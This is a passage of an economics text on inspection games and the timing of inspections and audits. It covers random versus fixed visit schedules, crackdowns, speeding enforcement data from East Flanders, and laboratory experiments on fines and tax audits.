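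### Violations that continue until someone finds them

In Dresher's game, the inspector can detect a violation only in the period when it occurs. Many real violations leave lasting evidence. Stolen plutonium is still missing a month later, and a hidden waste pipe stays in place. The inspector will eventually discover such violations, so the evader gains by delaying detection as long as possible. Avenhaus and Krieger call this "playing for time" and trace the idea to the IAEA's aim of deterring states through the risk of early detection.

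The standard model covers one year, from time 0 to time 1. An inspection at the end of the year is sure to find any violation. The inspector can also make one interim visit, which finds any violation already under way. If the evader starts at time s, before a visit at time t, the violation lasts t − s. If the evader starts at or after the time of the visit, the violation lasts until the end of the year, or 1 − s.

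Diamond (1982), in *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections*, solved this game for an evader who can't see the inspections. The model also applies to machines that may break down. Breakdowns aren't deliberate, but a cautious engineer can plan checks as if they would happen at the worst possible moment.

An inspector who always visits at the midpoint of the year lets an evader go undetected for half a year. The evader can start violating at the beginning of the year and continue until the visit, or start just after the visit and continue until the end of the year. Any other fixed date leaves a longer gap either before or after the visit.

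A random date does better. In Diamond's solution, the inspector always visits between the start of the year and time 1 − 1/e, about 0.63 of the way through. Within that window, the probability density of a visit at time t is 1/(1 − t), so the chance of a visit in a very short stretch around t is the length of the stretch divided by the time left in the year.

An evader who could start at time t might instead wait one more day. Waiting gives up a day of violation, and the evader gains from it only if the visit falls on that day. A violation already under way would then end at once, while one that began just after the visit would run for the rest of the year, a gain of 1 − t. The chance of a visit on that day is one day divided by 1 − t, so the average gain is one day, which exactly offsets the day given up and leaves the evader no better or worse off for waiting.

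All start dates up to 0.63 must then give the evader the same average. An evader who starts at 0.63 knows that the visit has already happened and has the remaining 1/e of the year, or 0.37. A later start gives less. The random date therefore gives the evader an average of at most 0.37 of a year, about 134 days, compared with 183 days for a visit at the midpoint. No schedule can bring the average below this 0.37 if the evader starts at time 0 with probability 1/e and otherwise chooses a random start, suitably distributed, between time 0 and 0.63.

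The solution is easy to apply. The inspector draws a number u at random between 0 and 1 and visits at time 1 − e^(−u), measured as a fraction of the period. If the period is a year, a draw of 0.5 means a visit on day 144. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that a facility may not let anyone in at 2:17 on a Sunday morning, and suggest using the nearest practicable time.

The advantage grows with the number of visits. The table shows how many days a violation can run on average when the evader can't see the visits but knows how the inspector chooses them.

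| Interim visits in a year | Equally spaced, fixed dates | Diamond's random dates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 183 | 134 |
| 2 | 122 | 78 |
| 3 | 91 | 55 |
| 10 | 33 | 18 |

With fixed dates, the evader starts immediately after a visit and goes undetected until the next one. With random dates, it can't time its start so well and goes undetected for little more than half an average gap. Diamond showed that for a large number of visits, k, the undetected time is close to 1/(2k + 2/3) of a year, compared with 1/(k + 1) for fixed dates. An inspector who randomises in this setting therefore needs only about half as many visits for the same result.

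Randomising the visit date helps less when inspections can miss a violation. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, extended Diamond's single-visit model to such inspections. If the interim visit finds a violation only half the time, the best fixed date moves from the midpoint to a third of the way through the year, and a violation lasts 0.67 of a year on average. With the best random date, it lasts 0.61 of a year, by the formula in Avenhaus and Krieger. So randomising shortens the violation by only 9 percent, compared with 26 percent when the visit is reliable.

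### When the evader can see the visit

Now suppose the evader sees the visit when it happens. It can violate from time 0 until the visit, or wait for the visit and violate from then until the end of the year. If the visit comes at time t on average, the violation lasts t on average under the first plan and 1 − t under the second. At least one of these is half a year or more, whatever probabilities the inspector uses. A fixed visit at the midpoint limits the violation to exactly half a year, so no schedule can do better.

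Avenhaus and Canty (2005), in *Playing for time*, analysed a more general game of this kind, with several visits, false alarms and missed violations. When inspections make no errors and the evader is set on violating, their solution places a single visit at the middle of the year. The evader starts at time 0 or just after the visit, each with probability 1/2, and the violation goes undetected for half a year. With k visits, the inspector spaces them equally, and the violation goes undetected for 1/(k + 1) of a year.

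Diamond's random date performs badly here. Its average is 0.37, so an evader who waits for the visit has 0.63 of the year left.

| Undetected time, as a share of the year | Evader can't see the visit | Evader sees the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed visit at the midpoint | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Diamond's random visit | 0.37 | 0.63 |

With two or more visits the problem gets worse, because Diamond's inspector makes only one random draw and derives all the dates from it. If the draw puts the first of two visits on day 79, the second falls on day 236. An evader who knows the method and sees the first visit can calculate the date of the second, and so knows that the 157 days between them are safe. The gap between the two visits averages 153 days, compared with 122 for equally spaced visits.

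No single schedule is best against both evaders who can see the visit and evaders who can't. An evader who starts at time 0 goes undetected until the visit, which on average is the mean visit time, whether or not it can see the visit. One who can see the visit can instead wait for it and go undetected for the rest of the year. Under any schedule, the average undetected times for the two kinds of evader therefore add up to at least one year. If the inspector must use one schedule for a mix of both kinds, Diamond's random date is best when fewer than half can see the visit, and the midpoint of the year is best when more than half can.

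In Avenhaus and Canty's model, a random inspection date whose average is the midpoint works as well as the midpoint itself, though Avenhaus and Krieger see no advantage in using one. The two are equivalent because the evader in the model can start only at time 0 or immediately after a visit. A real evader can also wait and learn from the absence of a visit, a tactic that can work against a random date but not against the fixed midpoint. Suppose the inspector tosses a coin to choose between day 15 and day 350, which average to the midpoint. An evader who waits until day 16 knows which date the inspector chose and gets either 349 or 334 undetected days.

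These undetected times also determine how large a penalty the inspector needs for deterrence. Suppose a full year of violation is worth $100,000 and the evader pays a fixed penalty on detection. The penalty has to exceed $100,000 without an interim visit and $50,000 with a visit at the midpoint. With Diamond's random visit, $37,000 is enough if the evader can't see the visit, but the penalty has to exceed $63,000 if the evader can. False alarms raise these figures slightly, because they make compliance costly too.

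Dresher's inspectee also sees every visit, yet the inspector in that game gains a great deal by randomising. With two periods and one visit on a known date, the inspectee would violate in the other period, and the inspector would score −1 instead of −1/3. Randomising helps because a violation in this game lasts only one period and the inspector has to be there during it, so the inspectee must not know when the visit will come. If a violation leaves lasting evidence, any later visit will find it, and the inspector's main concern is to avoid long gaps between visits.

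At the plating works, too, the one-in-five daily draw was far better than a visit every fifth day at deterring a firm that decides each morning whether to dump. But if the firm installs a hidden pipe just after a visit, the next visit finds it after an average of five days under either schedule. The choice of schedule therefore depends on how long the evidence of a violation lasts as well as how much the evader can see.

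Whether an evader notices an inspection depends partly on the method. Avenhaus and Krieger give instruments and remote surveillance as examples that the inspectee may not notice, while people who come to the site are hard to miss. Avenhaus also stresses that the best strategy depends strongly on what the inspectee learns during the game. An evader may also learn from its neighbours. *A sequential Stackelberg game for dynamic inspection problems* (Guzmán, Riffo and colleagues, 2022) models an inspector who can visit only a few members of a group, none of them twice, while the inspectees tell one another about each visit as it happens. An inspectee that has been visited is then safe for the rest of the game, and all the others know how many visits the inspector has left.

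## When theory favours a fixed schedule over a random one

An inspector who can make very few visits can sometimes prevent more violations by announcing roughly where or when the visits will take place. Lazear's *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test* (2006) makes this point with a model of speeding drivers.

Suppose a road is 100 miles long and the police can watch 10 miles of it. A driver gains 1 from each mile driven too fast and pays a fine for each such mile that the police are watching. If the police choose their 10 miles secretly and at random, every mile carries a one-in-ten chance of a fine. With a fine of 20, the expected fine is 2 per mile, which is more than the gain from speeding, so nobody speeds. If the fine is only 5, the expected fine falls to 0.5 per mile and everybody speeds along the whole road. The police would then do better to announce which 10 miles they are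 watching. Drivers would still speed on the other 90 miles, but they would slow down on those 10 because a certain fine of 5 outweighs a gain of 1.

The police can do better still by announcing a stretch longer than they can watch. With a fine of 5, drivers obey the limit wherever the chance of a fine is above one in five. The police can therefore announce a 49-mile stretch and hide their 10 miles of patrols at random within it. Speeding there costs an average of 1.02 per mile in fines, just enough to deter it. This protects almost five times as much road as announcing the patrols' exact locations would.

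The same method is effective at the plating works when the fine is only $4,500. With that fine, a one-in-five draw every day deterred no dumping. Suppose the regulator instead declares Mondays free of inspection and makes a one-in-four draw on each of the other four working days. The average number of visits stays the same, but dumping on any of those four days now brings an average fine of $1,125, more than the $1,000 it saves, so the firm dumps only on Mondays.

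Lazear applied the model to school tests, where the syllabus corresponds to the road and the test questions to the patrols. Critics of high-stakes tests complain that teachers cover only what will be tested. Lazear concludes that schools should still announce exactly what the test requires when students find learning hard, because these students might otherwise learn nothing. Students who learn easily are like drivers facing the large fine, and leaving the topics unannounced gives them a reason to study the whole syllabus.

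### Crackdowns and the response curve

In Lazear's model, all drivers gain the same amount from speeding. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, let people differ in ways the police can't see. In a random crackdown, as they define it, the police tell a group in advance that they will monitor it more closely, even though its members are no more likely to offend than anyone else.

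Their introductory example has 100 citizens. Half would never commit a crime, and the other half will commit one unless they are certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If they choose them at random, everybody faces a one-in-two chance of a check, and all 50 potential offenders commit a crime. Suppose instead that half the citizens have brown eyes and half have blue, that eye colour has nothing to do with crime, and that the police check everyone with brown eyes and nobody else. Only the 25 potential offenders with blue eyes then commit a crime, so the crime rate falls from a half to a quarter with the same number of checks.

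The general argument is about the response curve, which shows how much inspectees comply at each level of inspection risk. The table gives two invented curves for a large group of firms.

| Chance of a visit | Compliance if firms respond to small risks | Compliance if firms ignore small risks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 20% | 60% | 15% |
| 40% | 80% | 80% |

A regulator with enough visits for an average risk of 20 percent could give every firm that risk, or it could expose half the firms to a 40 percent risk and leave the rest alone. Concentrating the visits on half the firms gives 45 percent compliance on either curve. Spreading them evenly is better on the first curve, where it gives 60 percent compliance, but much worse on the second, where it gives only 15 percent.

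The first curve is concave: each extra unit of risk adds less compliance than the one before. An even spread of risk therefore always gives at least as much average compliance as an uneven one. The second curve has a threshold below which extra risk adds little compliance, so moving visits from some firms to others can raise average compliance by lifting the others above the threshold.

Eeckhout and colleagues prove that the police never need more than two levels of risk. If two groups face different risks, their average compliance lies on the straight line between two points of the curve, and the police can move along that line by changing the sizes of the groups. A third level can't raise average compliance above the best such line. The result also implies that, with a slightly larger budget, the police should enlarge the crackdown group and leave both levels of risk unchanged.

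The argument applies to dates as well as people. A fixed calendar concentrates the risk of inspection on a few days, whereas a constant hazard spreads it evenly across all days. If effort on each day depends only on that day's risk, a concave relationship between the two favours the constant hazard, while a threshold can favour a partly predictable calendar. The shape of this relationship therefore needs to be measured, as Gandhi and colleagues do for American nursing homes.

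Both versions assume that inspectees can't escape the crackdown by changing group or day. That holds for eye colour, but a firm can often move its dumping from Tuesday to Monday. If all of Tuesday's waste goes into the river on Monday, the inspection-free day at the plating works achieves nothing. The curve may also shift over time, because inspectees may find loopholes once they have had time to adjust (Cato Institute, 2022).

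Eeckhout and colleagues tested their theory on speeding in the Belgian province of East Flanders, using records of radar checks on about 6.5 million vehicles from 2000 to 2003. The police announced some checks through newspapers, radio, the internet, shops and restaurants. An announcement named a six-hour window and a section of motorway, typically 30 to 40 kilometres long, but not the direction of traffic or the exact place. The police also hid the radar. This arrangement closely resembles the one for the 49-mile stretch in the speeding example.

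The radar ran for about three of the six hours and covered one of two directions, so a driver on an announced section had about a one-in-four chance of passing it while it was on. On the A14 motorway, the chance was 1 or 2 percent on days without announcements, and lower still on unannounced sections during a crackdown on another section. The police therefore used roughly two levels of risk, as the theory predicts.

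Enforcement was limited by the number of tickets the police could process, which more than doubled from 33,951 in 2000 to 78,136 in 2002. Over the same period, announced checks rose from 1.2 to 6.2 percent of all possible combinations of section and time. The chance of meeting the radar during an announced check on the A14 hardly changed, at 26 percent in 2000 and 24 percent in 2002. The police had extended the crackdown without making it more intense, again as predicted. The theory fits less well on days without announcements, when the chance rose from 1.1 to 2.4 percent although the theory predicts no change.

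The raw ticket counts are less consistent evidence of deterrence. In 2001, the police ticketed 5.1 percent of the vehicles that passed an announced radar and 7.9 percent of those that passed an unannounced one. The announced rate was also lower in 2000 and 2002, but in the first half of 2003 it was higher, at 1.8 percent against 1.2 percent. These counts combine different roads and seasons, which Eeckhout and colleagues account for in their analysis. They conclude that the value of the lives saved by a little more enforcement was close to its cost.

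Drivers had little reason to avoid the announced sections. The alternative was a country road with traffic lights and a limit of 50 to 90 kilometres per hour, while slowing by 20 kilometres per hour on the motorway added about three minutes. Inspectees who can easily wait until a crackdown ends would respond differently.

### Incentives and information

A regulator may also want to know how an inspectee is doing, apart from any effect inspections have on the inspectee's conduct. Varas and colleagues analyse the best timing of inspections for a regulator that wants both to gain this information and to influence conduct.

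In their model, a firm's income depends on its reputation, the public's estimate of the chance that its quality is high. Shocks arrive at random, and after each one the firm's quality is high with a probability equal to its effort at that moment. The regulator can't see effort, but an inspection reveals current quality, and the regulator publishes the result. There are no fines. The regulator commits to a schedule that keeps the firm at full effort all the time.

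Effort today benefits the firm only at the next inspection, and only if no later shock has changed the firm's quality by then. The firm therefore discounts the next inspection at the interest rate plus the rate of shocks. Suppose the interest rate is 10 percent, there is one shock a year on average, and the cost of effort is 0.2 on a scale where a firm known to be of high quality earns 1 a year. By the formula in Varas and colleagues, the firm makes full effort only if, at every moment, the next inspection has a discounted weight of at least 0.22, where an inspection today would have a weight of 1.

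With fixed dates, the regulator has to visit every 16.5 months to keep the weight from falling below 0.22. The weight is 0.22 just after a visit and climbs to 1 as the next one approaches, so the firm has a stronger incentive than it needs on almost every day. With a constant hazard, the weight is the same every day, and the regulator can set it at exactly 0.22 with only one visit every 3.2 years on average. If the regulator visited that rarely on fixed dates, the firm would make no effort for the first 22 months after each visit.

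A constant hazard is therefore the cheapest way to provide incentives in this model, but it is a poor way to gather information. The regulator knows the firm's quality exactly on the day of an inspection, and this knowledge gradually goes out of date. Under a constant hazard, some inspections come so soon after the last that the regulator learns almost nothing new.

Varas and colleagues illustrate the value of information with two schools. Parents know that one is weak and are unsure about the other. The uncertain school would attract every pupil if parents knew it was good and half if they knew it was bad. If they think the chances are even, it attracts three quarters, which is too few if it is good and too many if it is bad. A regulator who cares about the pupils therefore has a reason to inspect the school even if its staff need no encouragement. If information is the only aim, the best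 schedule has a fixed interval between inspections, though the interval may be different after a good result than after a bad one.

When both aims matter, the best policy often combines the two schedules. After each visit, the firm has a fixed holiday from inspection. When the holiday ends, the regulator either inspects the firm immediately, with a set probability, or moves it to a pool where firms are randomly inspected at a constant rate, however long they have been there. The value of waiting for more information shrinks with time, because a regulator who has heard nothing for years learns little more by waiting another month. From then on, only the cost of incentives matters, and this favours inspecting at a constant rate.

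The table applies their formulas to the same example. All four schedules just keep the firm at full effort.

| Holiday after each visit | Chance of a visit when it ends | Average gap between visits |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3.2 years |
| 6 months | 21% | 3.1 years |
| 12 months | 57% | 2.4 years |
| 16.5 months | 100% | 1.4 years |

A short inspection holiday requires almost no extra visits, while a long one requires many. An agency that wants to avoid pointless return visits can therefore promise a few months without inspections and keep most of the advantage of a random schedule, as long as it compensates with a real chance of a visit on the day the promise expires.

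The best policy moves towards fixed dates when inspections are cheap, because the regulator then visits so often just to learn the firm's quality that the firm needs no further incentive. It moves towards random visits with a constant hazard rate when inspections or effort are expensive, or when quality is very short-lived, since a firm could then improve just before a known date and relax afterwards. Varas and colleagues expect that adding limited fines would favour fixed dates, because fines would provide some of the firm's incentive, but they don't solve that case.

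The period without inspections can also depend on the result of the last one. Varas and colleagues cite British schools, where from 2009 inspectors visited schools rated inadequate every two years and those rated outstanding every five. In the model, this pattern makes sense if information about bad schools is worth more than information about good ones.

### Breakthroughs and breakdowns

The firm in that model lasts forever, but many inspected projects end, and how people work on them affects when. In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?* (2023, last revised March 2025), Ball and Knoepfle show that this can make a fixed inspection schedule better than a random one.

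In one model, a worker on a long project chooses at every moment whether to work or shirk. Work can produce a breakthrough, which ends the project in success, while shirking can cause a breakdown, which ends it in failure. In the simplest version, an inspection reveals whether the worker has ever shirked, and a worker found to have shirked is fired. The inspector commits to a schedule in advance and wants the cheapest one that keeps the worker from ever shirking.

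Inspections at fixed, equal intervals are best if work speeds up breakthroughs by more than it prevents breakdowns. Ball and Knoepfle's examples are a start-up founder and a researcher. If work does more to prevent breakdowns, as in their examples of a guard at a nuclear plant and a bank managing its risks, random inspections that are equally likely at every moment are best.

The reason is that the inspector and a worker who plans to shirk discount the same future inspection at different rates. The weight each gives today to an inspection on a future date, called the effective discount factor, falls with time because of interest and because the project may end first, in which case no inspection takes place. The inspector expects the worker to work, so for the inspector only a breakthrough can end the project early. A worker who plans to shirk expects no breakthrough but may cause a breakdown.

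Suppose the inspector's effective rate is 100 percent a year, compounded continuously. An inspection on a fixed date 253 days away then has half the discounted cost of an inspection today, and so does one at a random date with a constant hazard of one a year. The inspector is indifferent between the two, but a shirker may not be. The table shows the discounted weight of the threat for shirkers with different effective rates.

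| Shirker's effective discount rate | Fixed date | Random date |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the inspector's | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Same as the inspector's | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half the inspector's | 0.71 | 0.67 |

A shirker who risks a breakdown has a high rate. By day 253 the project may well have collapsed, and a worker who has lost the job has nothing to lose by failing an inspection. A random date might fall in the first few weeks, when the job probably still exists, and the extra deterrence from these early dates more than offsets the weaker deterrence from late ones.

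Shirking on a project that needs a breakthrough postpones the success that would end the project, so a shirker can expect to still be there for the fixed inspection on day 253 and to fail it. Because that inspection is almost certain to catch the shirker, the chance of an earlier visit under a random schedule adds little deterrence. The random schedule also has a 37 percent chance of no visit within a year, which weakens deterrence more than the possible early visits strengthen it.

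The next table uses this to calculate the number of inspections for two invented jobs, ignoring interest. In both, a worker who shirked and was never inspected would earn twice as much over the life of the project as one who worked. On the breakthrough job, work brings success at an average rate of two a year, and shirking brings a breakdown at an average rate of one a year. On the maintenance job, the success rate is one a year and the breakdown rate is two.

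| | Fixed interval | Inspections per project | Average random interval | Inspections per project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough job | 8.3 months | 0.33 | 12 months | 0.50 |
| Maintenance job | 4.2 months | 2.41 | 6 months | 2.00 |

Each schedule is the cheapest of its type that prevents shirking. Random inspection costs 50 percent more than fixed dates on the breakthrough job, while fixed dates cost 21 percent more than random inspection on the maintenance job. The shorter interval still leads to fewer inspections on the breakthrough job because many projects succeed before the first fixed date. As the two discount rates move further apart, the extra cost of random inspection on a breakthrough job grows without limit. On a maintenance job where shirking pays twice as much as working, as it does here, fixed dates never cost more than about 44 percent extra.

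On the maintenance job, spreading the dates even more widely, so that each visit comes either very soon or very late, fails because a worker who gets past the early dates without a visit can then safely shirk. The coin toss between day 15 and day 350 fails for the same reason.

If the worker's conduct has no effect on how long the project lasts, fixed and random dates cost the same. Ball and Knoepfle infer that random inspection did better in earlier models because of what an inspection was assumed to reveal. In Lazear's model, police see only what a driver is doing at that moment. In the model of Varas and colleagues, a shock can wipe out the effects of past shirking before the inspector arrives, so the firm discounts an inspection more heavily than the regulator does. In the example above, the firm's rate is 110 percent and the regulator's is 10 percent, so the same arithmetic as on the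 maintenance job favours a random date. But Varas and colleagues find that a regulator who cares only about incentives should use fixed dates if it discounts the future at more than 110 percent.

The result for maintenance jobs also depends on the penalty being dismissal. If a regulator could still fine the culprits after a breakdown, the threat of punishment would not end with the breakdown, and the argument for random dates would be weaker. The model therefore suits an employee or a licence-holder better than a company that remains liable for past conduct.

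### Inspections that can miss shirking

Ball and Knoepfle also consider shirking that doesn't always leave evidence. The longer the worker shirks, the more likely an inspector is to find evidence. A second visit soon after the first is nearly worthless, because a worker who has just passed has had little time to leave new evidence. This gives the inspector a reason to space visits apart.

For breakthrough jobs, fixed intervals remain best. For maintenance jobs, the best schedule depends on how quickly shirking leaves evidence. If evidence appears quickly enough, each visit is followed by a period without inspections. The inspector then visits at the end of that period with a set probability. Otherwise, the chance of a visit stays the same at every moment until one occurs. If evidence appears slowly, fixed intervals are best. The table gives the best schedule for the maintenance job above,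 calculated from their formulas.

| Average time before shirking leaves evidence | Best schedule |
|---|---|
| None | Constant hazard, averaging one visit in 6 months |
| 18 days | 56 quiet days, a 30% chance of a visit at their end, then a constant hazard averaging 149 more days |
| 73 days | A visit every 103 days |

In this example, the inspector should switch to fixed dates once evidence takes more than about eight weeks to appear. A poor test therefore requires more visits and removes the benefit of surprise, even on a job that would otherwise call for surprise visits. The schedule in the middle row has the same form as the holiday policy of Varas and colleagues, but their regulator waits because an early visit would reveal little about quality, while this inspector cares only about incentives and waits because the worker would almost certainly pass.

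These results assume that evidence never disappears. Ball and Knoepfle also let it fade while the worker is working, as when a student crams before an exam or a firm repairs its equipment the week before a visit. If it fades fast enough, a constant hazard of inspection is best again, even for some breakthrough jobs. When work and shirking have equal effects on the length of the project, fast enough means that evidence disappears under work at least as fast as it builds up under shirking. A worker who knows the inspection date could then shirk for most of the interval and clean up at the end, and only an unpredictable date prevents this.

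### Inspectees who report their own violations

An inspector can also ask inspectees to report their own failures. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) models a firm whose compliance depends partly on effort and partly on chance, and tends to persist once gained or lost. The firm knows whether it complies, but the inspector can find out only through a costly visit. Wagner and Knoepfle look for the arrangement that is best for the inspector and in which the firm reports every failure truthfully.

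In that arrangement, the inspector achieves the highest possible compliance by visiting on fixed dates. While the firm reports that it complies, it pays no fine unless one of the periodic visits exposes a false report, in which case it pays the maximum. When the firm admits a failure, the visits stop until it reports that it complies again, because the inspector would learn nothing from checking an admitted failure. The firm pays penalties during this time, which gives it a reason to return to compliance quickly.

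## Laboratory experiments on inspection and audit

Researchers can pay people to play an inspection game in a laboratory and compare their choices with the equilibrium. Rauhut (2009) tested the penalty paradox this way in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* The paradox is the theoretical result that a heavier penalty makes the inspector inspect less and leaves the violation rate unchanged. Rauhut and Junker (2009) give the details in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*. Both papers describe the same design with 196 subjects, so they are best counted as one experiment.

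### Heavier fines and better-paid inspectors

The participants at the University of Leipzig first earned money in a knowledge quiz. A computer then made each of them an inspectee or an inspector for 30 rounds, and formed new groups of two inspectees and two inspectors each round. Each inspectee could steal from the other, gaining 5 points and costing the victim 10. Each inspector could pay 5 points to check one inspectee, and earned 10 for finding a theft. A thief who was caught paid a fine of 6 points in half of the rounds and 25 in the other half. Some sessions began with the low fine and others with the high one.

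In equilibrium, the theft rate is the cost of an inspection divided by the inspector's reward, which is 50 percent with either fine. The inspection rate is the thief's gain divided by the fine. The observed ranges in the table cover the middle half of the round-by-round averages.

| Fine | Rounds | Theft: predicted | Theft: observed | Inspection: predicted | Inspection: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
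| 6 | 1–15 | 50% | 54–66% | 83% | 48–56% |
| 6 | 16–30 | 50% | 64–72% | 83% | 54–64% |
| 25 | 1–15 | 50% | 44–52% | 20% | 42–56% |
| 25 | 16–30 | 50% | 33–46% | 20% | 31–40% |

Inspectors inspected less when the fine was heavier, but the drop was much smaller than predicted. Theft also fell, which the theory rules out. In Rauhut and Junker's statistical analysis, the fine affected theft more strongly than it affected inspection.

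The heavier fine worked because the inspectors were slow to adjust. They checked so rarely under the low fine that a theft earned 1 to 2 points on average, and so often under the high fine that it lost 3 to 9. Inspectees responded to these incentives, but at least a third of them usually kept stealing at a loss. The inspectors had no budget to use up and no manager to satisfy, yet they still didn't cut their inspections enough for the paradox to hold.

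Participants who faced a given fine in the second half of a session were closer to the predicted inspection rate than those who faced it in the first half, but further from the predicted theft rate. These differences were all in the direction that would have earned participants more points, given what the other side was doing. They could reflect learning or a contrast with the previous fine. Rauhut fitted a learning model to the choices and concluded that people learn slowly in this game, so 15 rounds may be too few to reach the equilibrium.

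Rauhut and Junker also simulated players who choose the better action given the average behaviour they have seen from the other side. These players reproduced the equilibrium rates on average, with large swings around them. When chance made up about half of each decision, the simulated rates resembled those of the Leipzig students. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters because people are not fully rational. However, they picked the amount of chance that fitted the data, so the simulation offers a possible explanation but does not test it separately. They also acknowledge that the results depend on the kind of randomness they assumed.

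The same theory predicts that paying inspectors more for each catch should reduce violations without changing the inspection rate. Rauhut (2015), in *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, tested this with another 200 people. Theft fell, as predicted, but inspections rose. In both experiments, people responded to their own payoffs as well as their opponents', whereas in equilibrium only the opponents' payoffs should matter. The results give governments some reason to expect that either raising fines or rewarding inspectors would reduce violations.

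### Known and unknown audit chances

An inspector who can't make more visits might still try to deter violations by hiding how likely a visit is. Economists call an unknown probability "ambiguity" and reserve "risk" for known odds. Experiments on this tactic have mostly used tax games, where participants report an income to a computer that audits some of the reports.

Results conflict on whether uncertainty about enforcement increases compliance. *Ambiguity on Audits and Cooperation in a Public Goods Game* (Dai, Hogarth and Villeval, 2014) summarises several of the experiments. Friedland (1982) found that vaguer information about audits raised compliance, but Spicer and Thomas (1982) found no such increase. Alm, Jackson and McKee (1992) found that uncertainty raised compliance in a plain tax game but not when the payments financed a public good. DeAngelo and Charness (2012) framed the choice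 as whether to speed. Participants sped less when they knew the odds of two enforcement regimes but not which one applied.

In theory, too, uncertainty about the audit probability could raise or lower compliance. Snow and Warren showed that it encourages compliance only among people who dislike ambiguity. They also found that people who revise their beliefs after each audit, or each year without one, may evade more than people who don't.

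The effect of hiding the chance of inspection depends largely on what people guess it to be. The firm at the plating works complies if it believes the daily chance of a visit is above one in six. If the true chance is one in five, hiding it can only reduce compliance, since the firm might guess one in ten, whereas if the true chance is one in ten, hiding it can only help, since the firm might guess too high.

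### Fixed rates and fixed numbers of audits

Tax authorities usually budget for a certain number of audits, not a fixed audit rate, so a taxpayer's risk of an audit depends on how many other people file suspicious returns. Tan and Yim (2011), in *Can Strategic Uncertainty Help Deter Tax Evasion?*, compared the two arrangements with 192 students at Tilburg University, who played 30 rounds in groups of eight.

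In each round, a participant received an income of either €25, with a tax of €12.50, or €10, with a tax of €2.50. The computer audited only reports of low income. A high earner who reported the low income kept €22.50 without an audit and €2.50 with one, compared with €12.50 for an honest report. Cheating therefore earned more on average than honesty if the chance of an audit was below one half.

The computer audited each low-income report with a probability of 40 percent under the first rule, and at most two reports in each group under the second. Tan and Yim tested the second rule twice, once with a 50 percent chance of a high income and once with 90 percent. When most people are high earners, there are few honest low earners whose reports might be audited instead of a cheat's.

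The last row of the table is calculated from the cheating rates that Tan and Yim observed.

| | 40% audit rate | Two audits, 50% high earners | Two audits, 90% high earners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted share of high earners who cheat | 100% | 100% | 0%, 43% or 100% |
| Observed share | 61% | 57% | 34% |
| Approximate chance that a cheat faces an audit | 40% | 32% | 58% |

The difference in cheating between the first two columns could easily be due to chance, so uncertainty about other people's reports had no clear effect on compliance. Yet the second rule used only about two audits per group in each round, compared with 2.6 under the first.

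Cheating was much rarer in the third column, and Tan and Yim attribute this to greater uncertainty about what other participants would do. The game has three equilibria in this case, because cheating pays only if many others cheat. But a cheat's chance of being audited was also nearly twice that in the second column, and above the one-half threshold, so an ordinary fear of audits could explain much of the fall.

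About four in ten high earners reported honestly in the first two columns, even though cheating would have earned them more on average. Some may have disliked the risk. A sense of duty also seems to have mattered, because participants who felt more obliged to comply cheated less in two of the three treatments.

It is hard to generalize from these choices to real inspectees because the stakes were small. The Tilburg students, most of whom studied economics or business, earned €16.23 on average for about an hour, and the computer drew only one round of the tax game for payment. An audit cost a student who had cheated only €20, half in evaded tax and half as a fine. No student could lose a licence or a reputation, and none had a competitor who was saving money by breaking the rule. Such an experiment is therefore more informative about the direction of a response than about its size. Students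 also couldn't move a violation to another day, watch for the inspector's car or ask a neighbour about the last visit, as a firm can.

Other experiments let the chance of an audit depend on a taxpayer's record or report. According to Tan and Yim, Clark and colleagues (2004) found that purely random audits deterred more evasion than two rules based on past compliance, but required more audits. Alm and colleagues (1993) had the most success with a cut-off rule, which audits reports below a certain income. Alm and McKee (2004) found that a rule focusing on reports that differ from the group average worked best when combined with some random audits.

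### Irregular audits and the memory of them

Dai and colleagues asked how long an audit regime influences people after the audits stop. In Lyon, 210 students played 50 rounds in fixed groups of three. In each round, everyone received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a group account, which returned half a token to each member for every token in it. Keeping a token therefore left its owner half a token better off and each of the other two half a token worse off. If the computer audited the round, anyone who had contributed less than the average of the other two paid a fine for each token of the shortfall.

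The students knew that audits might happen but not how often. In one treatment, the computer audited each of the first 22 rounds. In the others, it audited three, five or seven of those rounds, mostly at random. After round 22, it stopped auditing in every treatment, and nobody told the students. Most of the students were also paid to estimate the chance of an audit in each round.

| Audits in rounds 1–22 | Fine per token | Average belief, rounds 1–22 | Average contribution, rounds 1–22 | Average contribution, rounds 23–50 |
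|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 1.25 | 68% | 15.3 | 8.2 |
| 7 | 3.75 | 48% | 15.4 | 13.9 |
| 5 | 3.75 | 48% | 14.9 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 43% | 12.2 | 9.8 |
| 7 | 1.25 | 50% | 11.7 | 8.4 |

Seven irregular audits with a triple fine supported as much cooperation as constant audits did, and the effect lasted much longer. In the final round, after 27 rounds without an audit, students in the irregular-audit treatment still contributed 10.3 tokens, compared with 3.3 after constant audits.

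Psychologists have long known a similar pattern in animal training. A habit rewarded every time dies out soon after the rewards stop, while one rewarded only occasionally persists. Someone who has been audited in every round notices the first gap at once, but someone used to irregular audits has seen many gaps before and may take longer to realize that the audits have stopped.

Dai and colleagues model this as a belief that moves part of the way towards each new observation, with larger steps when audits have been regular. With the step sizes in their simulation, three rounds without an audit would lower a belief from 90 percent to 30 percent after constant audits, but only from 50 percent to 38 percent after irregular ones. The students' stated beliefs broadly followed this pattern.

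The students who experienced irregular audits also overestimated the risk. Those who saw three audits in 22 rounds, a rate of 14 percent, put the chance of an audit at 43 percent on average. The payment scheme may have inflated this figure, because the way it rewarded accuracy made 50 percent a safe answer. An inspector who can make very few visits could benefit from such overestimates, as long as inspectees don't tell each other how often they are inspected.

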